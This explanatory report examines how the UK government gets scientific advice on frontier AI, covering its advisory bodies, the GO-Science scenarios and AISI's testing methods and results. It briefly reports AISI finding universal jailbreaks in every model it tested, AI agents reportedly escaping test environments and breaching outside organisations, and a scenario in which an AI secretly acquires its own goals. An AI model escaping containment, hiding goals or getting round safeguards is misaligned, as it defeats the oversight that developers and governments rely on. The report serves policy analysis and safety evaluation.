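# Scientific advice to governments on frontier AI: whether advisers have the expertise to keep up

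## How governments get scientific advice, and why frontier AI strains it

Scientific advisers tell ministers what researchers know about a question, how sure they are and what it might mean for policy, but ministers make the decisions. Over many decades, governments have built offices, committees and laboratories to provide this advice, mostly on subjects like disease, weapons, floods and nuclear accidents. They now need the same service for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

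The need for advice is clearest when a new model appears. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems. British ministers then needed to be told what it could do, how sure the testers were and what it meant for the country. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the same job would take a person about 20 hours. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

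Politicians and regulators had to work out what this meant for the country. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise. About a week later, the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services, citing AISI's evaluation and the ministers' letter.

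### Four jobs of advice

Advisers do four different jobs, and the jobs call for different people.

Looking ahead means spotting developments before they matter and working out where they could lead. In the UK, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) leads this work, and in July 2026 it set out five scenarios for AI (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). Some of the work is informal. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told MPs she had sat on expert committees where each member had to describe a "weird and interesting thing" they had seen lately (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

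Assessing present evidence means reading what already exists and telling a minister what it supports. Standing committees do much of this. There are over 70 of them, on subjects from drug misuse to emergencies, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) describes their task as helping departments find, interpret and understand scientific information.

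Governments have long kept laboratories to produce new evidence through testing, and AISI does the equivalent job for frontier AI. The Ministry of Defence, for example, maintains expertise in chemical and biological weapons, though it seldom uses that expertise. Tamsin Mather, who was covering part of the ministry's chief scientific adviser role, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the country sometimes needs it "desperately", and gave the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury as an example.

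In an emergency, advisers have only hours or days to do all of this. They give their best answer from whatever information is available, and ministers may act on it the same afternoon.

An advisory body can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. A committee that spends a year on a careful assessment is little help in a crisis, and a team that can break a model's safeguards in a day may know nothing about the model's effect on employment.

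### The UK machinery

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) gives independent scientific advice to the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Harold Wilson appointed the first one, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to the Institute for Government. Angela McLean has held the post since April 2023. Her research field is the mathematical modelling of infectious disease, according to the UK government's *Professor Dame Angela McLean*.

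Nobody could be a specialist in everything the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) covers. John Beddington, a population biologist who was GCSA from 2008 to 2013, recalled in Civil Service World's *Facts and figures* that his brief was "all science and engineering in the UK", and he decided early on that the job needed a network of people. The Institute for Government quotes him describing the role as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion."

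GO-Science, the GCSA's office, runs long-range foresight work, writes rapid technology assessments, supports the other advisers and keeps the emergency arrangements ready. According to the Government Office for Science's *About us*, it is operationally independent but administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department is new. Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) that the incoming Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026 and split its duties.

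Most ministerial departments also have their own chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* says the adviser should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside government. The government's *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025) gives the usual term as three years, with a possible extension to five. The advisers challenge their departments' use of evidence and meet as a group every week.

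The posts vary despite their shared title. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took evidence in January 2025, DSIT was almost two years old, and its adviser, the machine learning specialist Chris Johnson, had been there seven months. At the Treasury, the director general for growth filled the role. McLean agreed with the committee's chair that this person helps other advisers deal with the Treasury rather than giving the Treasury scientific advice. Access to ministers also varied. Johnson had met one four days before the hearing, while Mather, nearly four months into the defence role, had not met a minister or asked to.

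The Council for Science and Technology is a panel of senior people from universities, business and finance that advises the Prime Minister on questions that cut across departments. Under its *Terms of reference*, the Prime Minister appoints members for three years at a time, and the GCSA chairs it jointly with an independent member. The council meets quarterly and sees the Prime Minister at least once a year. The independent co-chair can act for the council when a request is urgent.

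The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises COBR, the ministerial committee that runs the response to a national crisis. COBR activates SAGE, but the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who chairs it, can call a precautionary meeting beforehand. SAGE has no standing members, so each emergency brings in different experts. As of April 2025, SAGE's *About us* page lists activations from swine flu in 2009 to avian flu in 2024, including volcanic ash, Fukushima, an unsafe reservoir and COVID-19, but none for AI. The GCSA might also have fewer experts to call on in an AI emergency because, as the Institute for Government points out, the GCSA has to rely on a smaller circle with security clearance for national security matters.

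Very little of this rests on statute. The chief medical officer's role is statutory, but the GCSA's is not, and no legislation defines its scope. SAGE has no statutory basis either. The Council for Science and Technology works under terms of reference and has the status of an "expert committee". The AI Council, a former panel that advised ministers on AI, was a "non-statutory expert committee". Ministers created AISI by administrative decision. A statute makes an adviser harder to ignore or abolish, though it does not improve the advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, for example, set up the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and obliges ministers to consult it before they change which drugs the law controls.

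The government also has AI advisers outside the older structure. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by the former GCSA Patrick Vallance, and AISI's move into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. There is also a post of Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, which Jade Leung gave up at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor "in due course". AISI's directors can address the Prime Minister without going through the GCSA, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI published on 30 November. So a Prime Minister who wants advice on a new model can ask several sources, and it isn't obvious whose advice should prevail if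 they disagree.

### Two kinds of expertise

Whether any of these people know enough depends on what they need to be able to do. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the specialist work themselves. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but they know enough to question specialists and judge their answers. Collins had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. After years among the physicists, he could follow their arguments and join in, but he could not have built a detector.

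An AISI engineer shows contributory expertise by building a simulated network, deciding how much computing power a model may use to attack it, and finding out why an attack stalled.

An adviser with interactional expertise knows enough about how tests go wrong to question a result, even without being able to program. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. Such an adviser would ask where the model got stuck. The institute explains that this happened in the ordinary IT sections of the simulation, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill against industrial controls. Someone new to the field might not ask, and might tell the minister that power stations are safe for now.

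The British system relies heavily on interactional expertise. In its guidance, the UK government expects chief scientific advisers to be capable of "operating with confidence well outside their own discipline". This seems right for a post that covers all of science, but advisers have to spend a lot of time with the people who do the work to gain interactional expertise, and it becomes outdated when they stop talking or the work moves on. People with contributory expertise also have to be willing to talk to them.

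### Why frontier AI is a hard subject

The most obvious difficulty is how fast AI capabilities are advancing. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The trade association techUK, in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, cited an AISI finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

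That figure comes from a discussion of cyber security and can't safely be applied to everything that models do. But if capability did double every four months, it would grow by about two-thirds between the meetings of a council that meets quarterly. Over a member's three-year term it would double nine times, growing by a factor of roughly 500. At the older pace, the factor would be about 23. Neither trend can be relied on to last that long, but if either did, most of what an adviser knew when appointed would be out of date before the term ended. Tests can also become outdated. AISI expects simulated networks without defences to become too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

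A fast-moving problem does not necessarily overwhelm the advisory system. In the pandemic, departmental advisers set up a research programme on the spread of COVID-19 at large events, and the UK government says it went from conception to delivery within four months. The ministers' letter about AI cyber threats came eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the advice in that case already existed, as techUK notes that the government recommended the same protections as for traditional attacks. Advisers would have faced a harder test if the model had called for new protections.

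During the pandemic, any properly equipped laboratory could study the virus, which gave advisers another advantage that AI advisers lack. A frontier model sits on its developer's computers, along with the records of its training and of the company's own tests. ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model for testing before its launch on 1 September 2026, though it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and the company had not publicly explained why when ITPro wrote. OpenAI, by contrast, had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Access therefore depends on the company and the model, and it can also depend on a foreign government. In June the United States imposed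 temporary export restrictions that shut foreign users out of two Anthropic models.

McLean told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that departmental advisers watch for new developments by drawing on the communities that generate knowledge in their fields, "which will be mostly academic communities". But much of the knowledge about frontier AI is inside a few companies, which is awkward for advisers whose contacts are elsewhere.

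Asking the companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because they don't always know what their models can do either. Developers train a model rather than programming each skill into it, so they have to test it to find out what it has learned. The results depend on how much effort goes into the testing. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on its simulated networks, and the model was still improving at that limit, so nobody knew the full extent of its abilities.

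Models can also behave in ways their developers don't expect. According to ITPro, Anthropic has admitted that AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) escaped test environments and breached outside organisations. ITPro has also traced AI incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to "misconfigurations" by a testing firm, so human carelessness probably explains part of this. These incidents are better evidence that developers can lose control of a test than that they misjudge what their models can do.

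Finally, frontier AI affects more than one department. McLean's rule is that GO-Science steps in when a matter is "deeply pertinent to more than one Department", which frontier AI nearly always is. Johnson gave the same committee an example of what can go wrong when a problem crosses team boundaries. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down computers at many organisations, it looked at first like a cyber-attack. If the government's response had been too narrow, the cyber team could have declared that the event wasn't cyber and left no one responsible for it. The same could easily happen with an AI incident.

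Treating AI as part of every subject, rather than as a separate one, works well for everyday uses. McLean suggested replacing "AI" with "statistics" when asking what departments spend on it, which shows how odd the question is, since departments use both in all their work. The approach works less well for a model that can take over a company network, because somebody has to understand that particular model.

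### Five views of where the expertise should come from

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. There are five main views:

- A general chief scientific adviser should stay at the centre, because someone who knows how to find and question the right specialists can handle any subject, AI included.
- Governments should employ people who test the models themselves, because otherwise they have to take the companies' word for what a model can do.
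- Independent panels of experts should weigh the evidence, so that neither a government nor a company controls the conclusion.
- Advisers should come from AI companies and the security services, because the newest and most sensitive information is already there.
- Advice should combine technical, social and security knowledge, because no single profession can judge both what a model does and what it will do to a country.

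These advisers differ in how quickly they get advice from the evidence to the person who decides, and in what happens to their knowledge when a government reorganises the bodies they work in. Testers and insiders tend to be faster than panels. The older posts look stronger on the second point. The GCSA's post has lasted sixty years without a statute, while AISI, which dates from 2023, has already changed both its name and its parent department.

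## The case for a general chief scientific adviser who draws on outside experts

Frontier AI raises questions that belong to many fields. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out six unknowns: how capable models will become, who will control and have access to them, how secure they will be, how widely people will use them, what they will do to jobs, and how far countries will cooperate. A machine learning researcher might know a lot about the first and something about security, but would depend on other people's knowledge of jobs or diplomacy as much as a biologist would.

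The best argument for keeping a generalist at the centre is that an AI specialist appointed as Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) would have gaps in their knowledge about as large as a generalist's, but in different places. Someone would still have to find the right specialists for each question, test what they say and put their answers together. John Beddington was describing that job when he called the GCSA a conduit for advice. The speed of AI progress arguably strengthens the case, because a researcher who leaves a laboratory for Whitehall soon falls behind the latest work, while the ability to spot a weak experiment lasts.

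AI researchers also disagree about basic questions, including whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. In evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Angela McLean said part of her job was to make sure the government heard the whole range of views, from people who expect "truly dreadful things" to people who see no way for them to happen. She said the split was not between companies and universities, and that there was so much room for opinion because there was so little evidence. A GCSA recruited from AI research would probably have already taken a side. Outsiders aren't automatically neutral either. McLean described herself as "a real AI optimist" in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023).

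### Finding, questioning and combining specialists

McLean describes careers like hers as T-shaped, combining deep knowledge of one subject with a broader working knowledge of others. Her own subject is the mathematics of infectious disease. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this depth is useful even when she is working on something else, because it makes her aware of how much specialists know that she doesn't.

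McLean finds specialists mainly through the network of about 20 departmental chief scientific advisers, so her access to expertise depends on who holds those posts. For AI, the most useful adviser has been Chris Johnson, the machine learning specialist at the science department, but he only arrived in mid-2024. In July 2023, when the government was preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit, the department had no chief scientific adviser, and McLean said it "desperately" needed one.

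McLean has also tried to collect warnings that a committee would normally filter out. Many departments have a science advisory council, a group of outside scientists who come in a few times a year. In 2023 she asked the chairs of these councils to ask each member, probably once a year, what the government should worry about and why, what she should read and who she could talk to. She told the chairs not to average the answers, even if the rest of a council thought one answer was ridiculous. This seems well suited to AI, where a few people may understand a new danger long before most of their colleagues take it seriously.

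The network also extends abroad. The 2023 summit led to an international report on the science of AI safety, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that she would sit on the report's advisory board for the UK and was pressing chief scientific advisers in other countries to take part. She knew those in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand best. When Lord Kamall asked which countries had thought hardest about AI, she was less specific, saying that the Americans and the Europeans had both given it a lot of thought and reached different answers, and that she had heard Singapore was well advanced. On this evidence, her foreign contacts were more useful for recruiting experts than for comparing what governments were doing.

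When McLean doesn't understand a specialist's explanation, she asks for another one. She told MPs in January 2025 that a good scientist will always try again, according to the UK Parliament transcript. People who are only repeating something they have heard can't put it in different words, so asking again also helps her find out how expert they are.

People outside a field can also spot some of its mistakes. McLean told the Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2024) about an experiment she had recently seen in a subject she did not know. Every treatment was different and the researchers had repeated none of them, so they could not tell a real effect from chance. She noticed because she had spent her career teaching science. She wants more senior civil servants who question evidence this way, and complained that the civil service doesn't always have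 a scientist's "constructive cynicism".

Combining the answers is harder when the specialists disagree. For the 2023 summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that McLean called "a sort of call to arms". GO-Science wrote the appendix, which she called "honest brokerage" because it set out what each side thought. This is a fair way to treat an open dispute, and ministers need to know the dispute exists. But a minister who has to decide something this month also needs to know which side has the better evidence, and may not learn that from a balanced summary.

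### What Parliament asked McLean about AI

MPs and peers questioned McLean about AI at least five times between July 2023 and January 2025. They often wanted firmer answers than she would give.

At the July 2023 hearing, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, cited a warning by Matt Clifford, an adviser to the Prime Minister, that the models expected within two years could create threats that kill many people. McLean neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. She said that AI was developing fast and that the latest models had surprised the people who built them, which is not what we normally expect of engineers. Clark pointed out that if Clifford was right, the government could not take its time over regulation. McLean replied that the pace of work had already changed and that the country should make sure it could measure how safe these products were. Given how little anyone could measure in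 2023, I can see no better scientific answer, but it did not settle Clark's point about urgency.

The committee also asked about her influence. Dawn Butler asked how the government's white paper on AI regulation dealt with risks that cross borders. McLean said she had not read that part and had not contributed to the paper, which came out just before she started. Clark asked whether she would be open about her advice on AI if ministers ignored it. She said only that the public interest was "a very important consideration". In her first three months she had attended a Cabinet discussion of AI but spent no time alone with the Prime Minister.

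In November 2023 Baroness Fraser asked whether the UK had warning indicators for AI like the ones it has for pandemics. McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that the UK could not have them yet for the catastrophic risks, because nobody could describe the steps between the present and the catastrophe. She said she could describe those steps in detail for a pandemic.

She illustrated the difference with an example from COVID-19 in the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser (one-off session)* (2024). In early 2020 the government knew how many people were dying of the disease but not how many had caught it, so advisers estimated infections from deaths. People who died on a given day had caught the virus about three weeks before. Advisers divided the deaths by the fatality rate to get the number of infections at that time, then used the doubling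 time to estimate how far the virus had spread since. With invented figures, ten deaths at a fatality rate of 1% would imply 1,000 infections three weeks earlier, and about 8,000 now if infections doubled every week. The estimate was crude, but advisers could make it because they understood how an infection leads to a death, whereas for AI there was no such chain of events to calculate from.

McLean thought AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was responsible for working out what could go wrong and how to measure it. She compared this with medicine, where researchers test a new drug in a test tube, then usually in animals, then in a very small number of people. She said AI had no equivalent of even those early tests, and the institute would have to invent them. She added that some people had argued to her that medicine was a bad model for regulating AI.

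In October 2024, Lord Wei asked McLean whether anyone could say "stop" if a use of AI inside government was going wrong, and she told him to ask the science department. Baroness Neville-Jones suggested outside commissioners, like those who oversee the intelligence services, and McLean offered to take the idea to Johnson. McLean said more about how the government should explain decisions made with AI. She drew on a Royal Society list of things to ask for, and agreed that people must be able to contest a decision, which victims of the Post Office's Horizon computer system had been unable to do.

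She also did not answer whether the government's promised central function for AI risk existed yet, which the committee was due to ask the minister an hour later. When asked whether there was enough public data to train models without copyrighted material, she said this was beyond her expertise. An adviser is right to admit this, because a guess from the GCSA could carry far more weight than it deserves. But who can halt a dangerous system isn't a very technical question, and a GCSA who has made AI a priority could reasonably know the answer.

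### How GO-Science built its first scenarios

The scenarios are the fullest example of what this kind of adviser can produce. GO-Science developed the first set in 2023, in time for the summit, and published it in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains the method, which combined expert workshops with "general morphological analysis", a systematic way to check which outcomes could plausibly occur together. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

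The team first listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves, whether a shortage of computing power would hold them back and how much people would misuse them. It then grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and very hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.

Next, the team gave each critical uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was AI that improved gradually and only responded to requests, with people overseeing it. The high outcome was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) that could improve itself and set its own goals. GO-Science admitted that these either-or choices were unrealistic, but used them to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

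Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce that number, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and looked for any that did not make sense together. If the team decided, for example, that low capability could not go with high use, it would eliminate eight combinations, one for each way the other three uncertainties could turn out (2 × 2 × 2).

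This process left 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful, and the team wrote a detailed story for each, restoring the complexity it had removed earlier. The experts did not vote on likelihood, so a scenario's selection does not indicate how likely it is.

The five scenarios were "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". None includes new action by the UK government, because officials are supposed to add their own policies and see what happens. GO-Science also left out mostly pleasant futures, since most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action. It warned that it had worked quickly, might have missed some evidence and expected parts of the scenarios to become outdated.

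### What changed in 2026

GO-Science produced the second edition, dated June 2026, with AISI and the science department. It largely kept the original uncertainties but, after comments from reviewers, separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. This brought the total to six. GO-Science also rewrote all the evidence behind the uncertainties and replaced the two extreme outcomes with scales from 1 to 5.

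The new scenarios have new names, and each has a score on every scale:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

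The scores are relative to what GO-Science thinks is plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI far more capable than the systems of early 2026. In Slow Burn, for instance, AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029, and the leading system has secretly acquired goals of its own.

The team does not seem to have repeated the elimination step. The Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology, but it mentions removing incoherent combinations and the experts' vote only when describing the 2023 work. For the new edition, it describes updating the uncertainties, evidence and scales, then rewriting the scenarios with help from workshops and reviewers. Repeating the full exercise would have been a lot of work, because six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations,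 although using only the two ends of each scale would reduce that to 64.

GO-Science added Augmented Growth, the only scenario with entirely new themes, to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. That is a sensible reason, and the new scenario corrects the gloominess of the first set. But adding a scenario for balance is different from working through the possibilities and finding that this one deserved a place.

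As a result, the scenarios leave out some important futures. Capability reaches 5 only in Take-Off, where security is at 1, so officials can't use them to test how a policy would work if AI advanced very fast and stayed under control. The set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it, though GO-Science accepts that this could happen, for example if laws or restricted access held people back. GO-Science also acknowledges that its uncertainties do not focus explicitly on AI's effects on society.

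### How a department can use the scenarios

In November 2023 GO-Science tried the first set of scenarios on some permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments. McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Wild West scenario, in which a mass of small providers replaces a few big companies, was probably the most challenging for them. One person thought the market would sort it out, while another thought regulators would have to design AIs to regulate the other AIs. Discovering this disagreement before a crisis is useful, but the officials had set aside a day to think about AI and would have been under much more pressure in normal work.

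GO-Science now recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they introduce a sudden shock and see what fails. GO-Science also encourages departments to adapt the scenarios to their own subjects.

To see how a stress test works, suppose a health department plans for AI to read most routine hospital scans by 2030, and so decides to train fewer radiologists.

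In Augmented Growth the plan does well, because AI improves diagnosis and the public largely trusts it, but many workers can't do their jobs properly when the systems fail. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare, and hospitals could be short of radiologists. In Transformation Economy the technology works, but two American companies supply the leading systems, and the NHS might be relying on a service that a foreign government could restrict.

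The department could respond by keeping enough radiologists to cover a long failure and making sure hospitals can switch supplier. Officials need no technical knowledge of AI to reach these conclusions, because specialists have already put that knowledge into the scenarios. But if the specialists got something wrong, officials would build the mistake into the plan without knowing it.

### AI in the National Risk Register

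The National Risk Register is the government's public list of serious risks. McLean told the Science and Technology Committee in October 2024 that it covered acute risks, which unfold over weeks or months. GO-Science and the Cabinet Office had spent two years on a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, such as climate change and skills shortages, which cause harm over a long time.

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the government's next risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the analysis of chronic risks also covered it. He added that the science department kept its own register of AI risks, which did include loss of control. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that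 republishes parliamentary records.

The chronic label suits some effects of AI, such as gradual job losses, but not all of them. A model that escaped its developer's control could cause an emergency within days. Jarvis said the scenarios in the national register are meant to inform emergency preparations, so leaving loss of control to a departmental list could lead emergency planners to pay it less attention. They would also have little experience of such emergencies, since SAGE had listed no activation for AI by April 2025.

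The government has at least brought more outside scientists into the process. In January 2025 McLean told MPs that the Cabinet Office had just appointed groups of experts to challenge the register's entries, which it now updates continuously. The appointments followed a lesson from the COVID-19 inquiry that governments need scientific advice before a disaster as well as during one.

McLean had earlier suggested that each entry should name the warning sign that would make officials reopen the file. Identifying those signs is a good use of specialists, but for catastrophic AI risks it runs into the problem she described to Baroness Fraser. Until somebody can describe the steps towards a disaster, officials don't know which signs to watch for.

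### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is, which makes them harder to use when a precaution costs money. In the hospital example, suppose that keeping extra radiologists costs £10 million a year and would save £100 million a year in a future like Slow Burn, but nothing in the others. The precaution is worth paying for if the chance of such a future is above 10%. The department can learn from the scenarios that such a future is possible, but not whether its chance is nearer 2% or 40%.

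GO-Science replies that this kind of uncertainty is different from ordinary risk, and that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. It adds that the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios, which is a good reason not to give each one a percentage. Percentages for the five scenarios would make sense only if exactly one of them had to come true, and any scenario that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

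It is a weaker reason for having no probabilities at all. GO-Science already expresses likelihood in words. It says, for instance, that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier. It could put numbers on narrower questions, such as whether AI will be able to do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, which is one of the main differences between the slower and faster scenarios. Forecasters could revise those numbers every few months without rewriting the scenarios. Officials could then use even rough numbers in their calculations.

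### Would a generalist notice a specialist's mistake?

The more serious worry is that a generalist may unknowingly pass on bad advice. McLean's habits offer some protection. Asking for a second explanation exposes people who are bluffing, and consulting people who disagree exposes mistakes that only one side makes. A scientist from another field can also notice a missing control or an experiment that nobody has repeated.

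These checks work less well when a specialist is sincere, fluent and wrong, because such a person can explain the mistake in many different ways. Consulting both sides doesn't settle who is right, either. In the first edition of its report, the Government Office for Science said that many experts doubted artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, while others, including some who were building frontier models, were more confident that it would. That was an accurate account of opinion in 2023. Progress since then has been closer to what the confident group expected, but a minister who had read the summary would have had no particular reason to favour their view.

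A defender of the general adviser could fairly answer that experts were divided, so a specialist in the post might have backed the wrong side with more conviction. The generalist at least told ministers that the question was open, and the scenarios gave them a reason to prepare for fast progress as well as slow.

But McLean could spot the flawed experiment only because somebody showed it to her. With frontier AI, the company that built the model often holds the details of the experiment, and McLean told peers in 2023 that this part of science had no tradition of reproducing results. Good questions are of limited use to a GCSA who has seen only the company's summary. To check the summary, she needs people who can get access to the model and rerun the test.

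## The case for government staff who test the models themselves

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people who can test models themselves. According to its website, AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The science department, DSIT, wrote in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

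The main argument for having testers inside government is that claims about AI models are very hard to judge without experience of testing them. Suppose a company announces that its model solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles. That figure depends on which tools the model had, how many tries it got and how much work staff put into its instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how testers spent two weeks improving a model's tools and instructions without changing the model itself, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. Someone who has done this knows to ask whether the company's 40% came before or after that kind of work.

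Safeguards are an even clearer case, because a company can truthfully say that it has them without saying how well they work. AISI's experts attack models to look for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it is supposed to refuse. They found one in every system they tested. But breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes, while breaking those of a different model, tested six months later, took over seven hours. How advanced the models were would have been a poor guide to this difference, since capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

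Testers also learn things early, because they often see a model before its launch and have their own records to compare it with. AISI measured the gap between freely downloadable models and the best commercial ones for most of 2025 but did not publish the figures until the summer of 2026. A minister could have had them months before anyone who relied on published research.

### From a model to a finding

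Before it can test a "closed" model, which runs only on its developer's computers, AISI has to ask the developer for access. For cyber tests, the developer also lets AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. This shows what the model could do for someone who had got around the filters.

The team then chooses a test. The quickest are sets of questions and small puzzles that a computer can mark. Others take longer, such as asking a model to write instructions for a laboratory experiment or to attack a simulated network. Trials with human volunteers are the slowest, but they come closest to showing whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, which is what a minister wants to know. In one trial, people without a scientific background tried to write a workable plan for a virology procedure. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of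 success of those using only the internet. As a hypothetical example, if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have.

A model's test score means little without a human score to compare it with. For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions in each subject and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were scoring about 60% higher than the experts in biology. That is a score of about 61%, so the models were still getting well over a third of the questions wrong. An adviser who had seen only the 60% figure could easily mislead a minister into thinking the models were close to perfect.

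For cyber tests, AISI mostly relies on experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person or how much experience it would need. Estimating is quicker than timing real people, but less reliable.

### How far behind are the open models?

An estimate that AISI published in 2026 shows how these steps fit together. It concerns "open-weight" models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. People can run these models privately and study them freely, but they can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies once they've been downloaded. The best closed models have always led in AISI's cyber tests. That lead gives defenders some time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards, and ministers need to know how much time that is.

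The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The team thought these two might be the best open models at hacking, and it needed nobody's permission to test them.

The team used 70 short tasks from its full set of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. AISI estimated that 18 of the tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, or 350 in all.

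The models also attacked simulated networks, including the company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April. That attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

The team converted scores into months by matching each open model with the closed model it performed most like and comparing their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a gap of four months. On the company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

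That range describes the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the company network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to keep a long plan going. It also didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

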